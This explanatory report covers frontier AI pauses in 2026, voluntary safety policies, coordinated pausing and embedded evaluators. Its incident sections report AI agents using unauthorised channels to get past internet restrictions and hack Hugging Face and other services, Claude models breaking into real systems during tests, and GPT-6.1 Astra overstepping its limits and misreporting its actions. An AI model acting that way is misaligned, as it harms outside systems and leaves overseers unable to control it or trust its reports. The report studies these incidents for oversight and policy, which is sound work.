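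In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It has since used this freedom for a delay that Amodei announced in November. He described the delay as precautionary and said that no safety incident had caused it, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported. But every company is free to pause, so the clarification gives rivals and the public nothing more to rely on.

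### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the old policy as binding. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated the conditions clearly, and that he hadn't promised they would never change.

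Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that rivals' behaviour might lead it to do so. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression of a firm commitment. He also thinks binding promises are harder to get right than he once believed, because a company in a fast-changing field can end up bound to something that doesn't improve safety. Williams and Freund agree that the old exception made every commitment conditional in principle, but fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought otherwise.

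Hardly anyone in this dispute wants Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Mowshowitz praises the company for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. But he objects that its next promise is now less credible, and he would like its staff to say "intending" instead of "committed".

The dispute also bears on democratic control. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that Anthropic used these commitments to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replies that the company meant to show that if-then rules could work, so that legislators would adopt them. He concedes that he and his colleagues made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the public gave up a chance of binding law for a promise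 that the company could withdraw. But Thomas says that if-then rules with precise thresholds did not work very well, in which case early legislation might have locked in a bad rule.

Williams and Freund raise three other concerns. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and may now weaken them without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. If the problem is collective action, regulation is the obvious solution, but Anthropic was doing less to promote it than its own argument implied it should.

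Karnofsky hopes other companies will make similar changes, because he expects achievable goals to reduce risk more than ambitious promises that nobody keeps. Whether the changes reduce risk depends on whether those companies copy the hard work as well as the flexibility. The complaint about regulation has less force than it did in early 2026, because Amodei has since asked Congress for mandatory waiting periods, and Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

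Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly, because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

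### When every developer adds "no extra risk"

That temptation remains, because Anthropic can still defend a decision by pointing to marginal risk, the risk that its own models add to what rivals' models would cause anyway. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy this way. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was not "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

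Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even when the developers together create a serious danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies sell models that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The chance of an attack each year is 10% if at least one of these models is on the market and 1% if none is. If one company alone withdrew its model, the attacker would use one of the other two, and the chance would still be 10%. Each company therefore correctly concludes that its marginal risk is zero, although the three together have raised the chance of an attack by nine percentage points.

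Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company acting alone can't avoid the risks from its rivals' models, but the three companies could avoid all of the added risk by withdrawing their models together. Instead, each treats the others' choices as fixed and uses them as part of its excuse for not withdrawing its own models.

Standards can also slip one release at a time. If every developer allows its new model to be one percentage point riskier than the riskiest model already available, ten releases in a row raise the accepted risk by ten points.

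Marginal risk is a much weaker excuse when the danger is that a model escapes human control. An attacker who already has one capable model gains little from a second, but a rival's uncontrollable system doesn't make another company's system safer. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, building the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, and its developer is responsible for the increase. The developer would instead have to argue, with separate evidence, that its rivals would behave worse in its absence.

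Anthropic has put some checks on this kind of reasoning. If it believes the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trustees must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

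These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they set no level of total risk at which the argument stops being acceptable. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while justifying a release than to a broken promise to pause. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, worries about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

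Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Such a body could set a limit on the risk from all three companies in the example and order them all to withdraw their models at once.

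## What happened when companies held back in 2026?

No such body existed in 2026, so the companies decided for themselves when to hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so several times between April and November. If displacement is as strong as some people fear, rivals should have gained customers, revenue or the best model in the meantime. There is little sign that they did, but most of the pauses were too short, too narrow or too quiet to test this well.

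| Company and date | What it held back | Stated reason | Length | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Public release of Claude Mythos | Cybersecurity risk | Open-ended | OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams |
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face incident and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's products stayed on sale, and Anthropic paused some training too |
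| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks, with some training still on hold on 31 August | OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions | 11 days at most | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol |
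| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its limits and misreported its actions | No new date | OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Anthropic's smaller research runs continued |

Meta also delayed a Muse model, and its chief executive cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That delay is weaker evidence about displacement, because Meta wasn't among the leaders and so had no lead to lose by waiting.

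### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported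 that the agents seem to have been trying to complete their assigned test, not pursuing a separate goal.

The incident led to restraint because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. Keeping a model off the market stops customers from misusing it, but doesn't prevent harm the model causes during training or testing. OpenAI therefore stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use internet tools, then let each kind of work resume once that work met stricter rules.

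Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, raised a second worry, though it had no part in the attack. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability and slowed its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

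### How much actually stopped

OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and only for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either. It also estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

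Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests in an outside company's test environment, and the UK AI Security Institute then reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal tests, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed.

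Anthropic had already taken less dramatic but possibly more expensive steps in the spring. In April it froze all changes to the tasks and scoring systems it used for reinforcement learning. The freeze lasted about a month, and the company found problems in more than 10% of those training environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

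OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the year. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run, permanently abandoned that model, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked the pause to the activity on those websites, but OpenAI's own report gives the training incident as the reason.

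OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which is counted from the original incident, so the wider pause may have been a few days shorter.

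OpenAI kept launching products while it held one back. It lists launches of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Between those dates, it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised limits and on telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says Astra was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Customers lost that improvement, but OpenAI was already offering them GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

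### Did a rival take the vacant place?

Mythos is the clearest case of a rival offering something similar to what another company held back. Anthropic said in April that it wouldn't release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. About a month later, OpenAI offered vetted teams protecting critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model more willing than usual to help with security work, according to The New Claw Times. OpenAI therefore also limited access, and it later restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This looks more like restraint spreading than backfiring, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution each time.

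The summer pauses are harder to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic cut back at about the same time, so neither had much opportunity to exploit the other's pause. Despite its pause, OpenAI launched Astra in September, and the model did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own cybersecurity tests.

Rivals also had little chance to speed up, or customers to leave, in response to the pauses. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its training pause after most of the training had resumed. The wider September pause was public for only about six days before it ended.

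The financial evidence is just as thin. The companies' posts about their pauses report no loss of customers or revenue. Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record in November, so its earlier restraint evidently didn't deter investors. But Amodei announced the delay to the next model 11 days after the shares began trading. The price had already dropped below the offer price the week before, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), so the announcement can't explain that drop.

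### Did rivals change their policies?

Disclosure had a clearer effect on rivals than the pauses did. OpenAI's account of its July incident prompted an investigation in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own. It also led Anthropic to strengthen the isolated systems in which it tests models. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new precautions, including real-time monitoring and a sealed test environment with no internet access by default. It also used details OpenAI shared to build simulations for testing its own models.

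It is less clear that either company copied the other's pause. The Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause. But Anthropic's had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it probably began before OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. Each company also had its own incidents to respond to.

Anthropic didn't present itself as following OpenAI. It said at the time that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim was too confident. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks on unreleased models had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its July incidents revealed.

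In November, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. They didn't announce a matching delay of any OpenAI model.

The federal government didn't follow the companies either. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans for Astra. After the September pause, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

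### Did holding back make the models safer?

The evidence that the pauses reduced the danger is mixed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

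Nineteen days after OpenAI published those results, the agent in the September training run got past its internet restrictions, even though the company had tightened its network controls over the summer. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop this run after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

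OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that gave them a route to the live internet. The company fixed the flaws before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in its monitoring during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

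The pauses allowed real repairs, but OpenAI's first round wasn't enough, and the company expects to "hit pause" again. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which chose when to stop and judged when it was safe to restart. Gina Neff, who runs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reported. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident partly addresses her criticism, but the investigators were examining what the agents had done and had no authority to decide when OpenAI could resume training.

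### From a few weeks to a year

Anthropic's November delay is the best guide to a longer pause, because it was the longest planned stop and no incident forced it. According to UA.News, Anthropic used the time to fix over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Its smaller research runs continued, and Amodei admits they will recover some of the lost time.

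*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would cut a two-month lead to about two weeks. A year's pause would put the same company ten months behind if its rival kept up the same pace. A Chinese developer that started nine months behind would finish three months ahead, or less if it depended on copying American work.

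UNN reports that a November METR study found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that holds, a year's pause would give up almost two years of progress at the rate without AI's help.

A long pause probably does disproportionately more harm to a company than a short one. During a two-week pause, customers keep using the existing model, researchers stay in their jobs, and rivals don't have time to plan and train a new flagship model in response. During a year-long pause, the existing model would become outdated, contracts would come up for renewal, and people who wanted to work at the frontier could leave. The companies also mostly paused when something had gone wrong or when they needed to improve their security anyway, so these pauses may have done them unusually little harm.

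The 2026 cases are evidence against the claim that a leader loses its lead if it shows any restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted important work for weeks and remained at the front. But nobody knows how far ahead they would have been without the interruptions, or whether carrying on would have caused another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The cases also don't show that a year's pause would fail, since a year would give rivals time to reciprocate and legislatures time to act. A rival that wanted to reciprocate would need to know whether the first company was still holding back, but OpenAI trained its most advanced models for three weeks in October before telling the public that it had restarted.

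## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Rival companies could slow down together without any of them falling behind the others, but only if they could check on one another and cheating had consequences. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed slowing down and had begun to admit outside evaluators. Their public pledges didn't include a common limit on training or release.

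A promise alone is weak because each company gains by breaking it. This table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival slows | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 6 | 1 |
| Company carries on | 7 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by carrying on. The rival is in the same position, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. An agreement needs three things to change this:

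1. A shared threshold, such as a level of hacking ability, that tells both companies when to slow down. If each sets its own, either can carry on and claim to be complying.
2. A check that each company has really slowed down.
3. A consequence for breach, such as a fine, damages under a contract, or public exposure.

A company that cheats while its rival slows down gains one point, so the expected penalty must be more than one to deter it. That requires a penalty above 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, or above 10 if they catch one in ten. But a company that expects its rival to cheat would lose three points by slowing down alone, so it will comply only if the expected penalty is above 3. If the expected penalty is between 1 and 3, each company will comply only as long as it trusts the other to, and inspectors are useful partly because they can reassure each company that the other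 is complying.

Karnofsky worried that some companies near the frontier simply want to win. If such a company valued overtaking a paused rival at 12 instead of 7, the expected penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter it. A voluntary agreement is unlikely to include a penalty that large.

### A pause that spreads from one company to the rest

In *Coordinated pausing*, written for GovAI in 2023, Alaga and Schuett designed an agreement for rival AI developers to slow down. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, and publish no related research. It would then notify the other developers, directly or through a third party, and they would pause work on their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would isolate the model, guard it against theft, find out why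 it failed and try to make it safer. Work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

This design makes it less costly for a company to admit bad news, because its rivals would have to stop too.

Alaga and Schuett don't specify which models count as "similar" to one that fails a test, and this determines how much less a company would lose by pausing with its rivals than by pausing alone. If only models about as capable as the failed one count, a company that is behind can keep training until it catches up. If much weaker models count as well, one bad test result could halt a large part of the industry. They also don't specify how dangerous a model's abilities must be to require a pause. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities, but the hard part is deciding which abilities are dangerous enough.

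Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
3. Developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

The 2026 pauses were closest to the first version, since each company decided for itself what to stop. The third version has partly begun, because METR now has staff working inside both companies. But their job is to investigate and publish, and a bad finding at one company doesn't oblige the other to act.

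### From three steps to five principles

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", a phrase he linked to a July letter of the same name. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. But he thought that an extra year or two for alignment work, before models became critically capable, could now greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

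His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

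The evaluators come first because they can check whether a company is keeping its later promises. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards together while legislation was still under way, since laws take time. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

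In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei turned to what the law should require of frontier companies. Diario TI sets out his five principles in some detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use.
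3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would observe the 60-to-90-day wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor with no human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

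Amodei's proposal is close to the legally required version of coordinated pausing, with inspectors and a real consequence for breach. Like that version, it doesn't specify values for the thresholds, which Amodei leaves to a qualified agency.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote a compliance framework for California's AI safety law, separate from its own scaling policy.

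Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan without waiting for Congress. It is delaying its next model's pretraining and now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computer clusters, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse.

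Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to impose. He calls the 14-day period a first step, but the gap also roughly shows how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. Google, one of those rivals, released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

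AI companies already publish long reports on their models' risks. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" to support the view that a long report isn't necessarily complete. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see what the company left out.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can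 challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a safety agreement involving four outside organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying models while they train. Apollo Research is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo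 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose report the station carried, that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

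Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations, but says it hasn't kept Altman's pledge. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own, at least with METR. Both companies resisted at first. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* say both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

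The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for a shared auditor to judge whether two companies had slowed down by the same amount.

Each company chooses its own evaluators. They report to the company and the public, and no regulator has to act on what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR raises its own money and reported in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

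### When a joint pause breaks antitrust law

Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", referring mainly to antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. They could see a joint promise to delay new models as such an agreement.

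| What companies might do | Likely position in US law | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down separately, even after seeing a rival do so | Lawful | There is no agreement |
| Ask Congress together for a limit | Lawful | Companies may lobby jointly, even for laws that reduce competition |
| Share information about attacks and security flaws | Usually lawful | It improves safety without limiting sales, unless they also swap prices or release plans |
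| Agree on common safety tests | Usually lawful | Courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition |
| Agree to delay training or releases | Risky without legal authority | It limits what customers can buy |

A good motive may not be enough to make such an agreement legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could argue that their agreement concerns product safety, not prices, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

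Conditional commitments are also legally risky. A company may announce its own plans, but regulators could see an invitation to collude if it publicly offers to delay a product on the condition that a named rival does the same. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as an auditor, could avoid some of these problems by passing on the warning that a model is dangerous. That works best if each developer then decides separately what to do, because competitors who exchange promises through an auditor still have an agreement.

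Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by requiring the delay or by exempting a joint one. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow the agreed plan a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Informal encouragement from a president doesn't create an exemption, so the White House accord wouldn't protect companies that relied on it to pause together.

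### Why should these companies set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Karpf says all of the proposals benefit the company. Anthropic could also revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its competitors more. Karpf points instead to former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

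Karpf is particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, an AI evaluator is there only with the company's permission. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon apply for one. If the company's funders paid evaluators as much as its employees, their independence would be in doubt. He expects something like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it audited.

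METR's fundraising addresses part of this. $71 million would pay about 175 people $400,000 each for a year, although METR has many other projects to fund. But money doesn't solve the problem of authority. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

Amodei's November proposals meet some of the objections Karpf raised in September. Evaluation would be mandatory, so evaluators would no longer depend on Anthropic's invitation, and a regulator could block a model whether or not Anthropic agreed. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't shield companies from being sued. Anthropic's lobbying will show whether it really wants these proposals or the draft bill it had earlier shared with Congress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint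 by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model.

Some slowdowns benefit the leading company. Many people suspect that all of them do, and Alberto notes that some readers saw the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's share offering. If a leader and a follower three months behind both stop for three months, the leader keeps its lead and sells the best model for three months longer. But a limit that begins at a capability threshold applies to the leader first, and the follower can use the time to catch up. If Anthropic were ahead, Amodei's fifth principle would therefore reduce its lead.

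Amodei also defended the company's record in a public reply to Calvin, listing choices that had lost it money or influence, including the delay to Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the decision to drop the old promise to pause. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples were expensive, but thinks circumstances forced the company into several of them.

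Karpf's question would become more pressing if the companies did reach an agreement. Customers can leave a company that slows down too much, but they have nowhere else to go if all the leading companies have agreed on the same pace. If the agreed threshold is too lax, it becomes the industry standard. The antitrust obstacle is useful here, because companies that need legal permission for a joint pause have to put their terms to officials who answer to elected politicians.

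Those politicians may not want a slowdown, or may want something much stricter. Alberto reported that President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". After Part 2, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that slowing down wasn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

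## Do national rules hand the lead to other countries?

Opponents of AI regulation warn that strict national rules will give the lead to a country without such rules. This is a serious risk if a rule stops American companies from training new models for longer than their lead over China, which is six or seven months according to the most relevant estimates. The objection is much weaker against rules that require testing, disclosure or better security.

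The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the opponents' position the "Regulation Sacrifice", because it asks a country to give up safety rules now in order to win the race. He argues that this makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A country can turn a burst of unregulated speed into a lead that lasts.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away.

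Abiri thinks all three are false.

### How far ahead is the United States?

A lasting lead looked especially doubtful in 2025. Abiri cited figures from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model's advantage there had shrunk from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap had fallen from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

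Newer estimates disagree about whether the gap has closed, mostly because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of ability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also relies on tests, but measures how long ago American models reached the scores that Chinese models get now. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used votes on Arena and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence.

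| Comparison | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models (Epoch AI) | Ability on many tests combined | Seven months on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14 |
| US and Chinese models (80,000 Hours) | Ability on dozens of tests | About six and a half months |
| US and Chinese models (Business Today) | Which answers users prefer | 2.7% in March 2026 |
| US and Chinese models (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*) | Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of performance | 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May |
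| Closed and open-weight models (Epoch AI) | Ability on many tests combined | Four months, or 8 index points, on average since January 2026 |

The Arena percentage is easy to misread because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the top scores in March as 1,503 for an American model and 1,464 for a Chinese one. On this scale, a 39-point difference means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023, according to figures in Fortune (2026), the difference was more than 300 points, which means users would have preferred the American model's answer at least 85% of the time.

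Chinese models have closed much of the gap in pleasing users. But Arena is a poor guide to who leads in hacking or AI research, because many users ask questions that several models can answer well. Heffernan describes a joint US–UK assessment that found Kimi K3, one of China's best models, performed significantly below the newest American models on cybersecurity.

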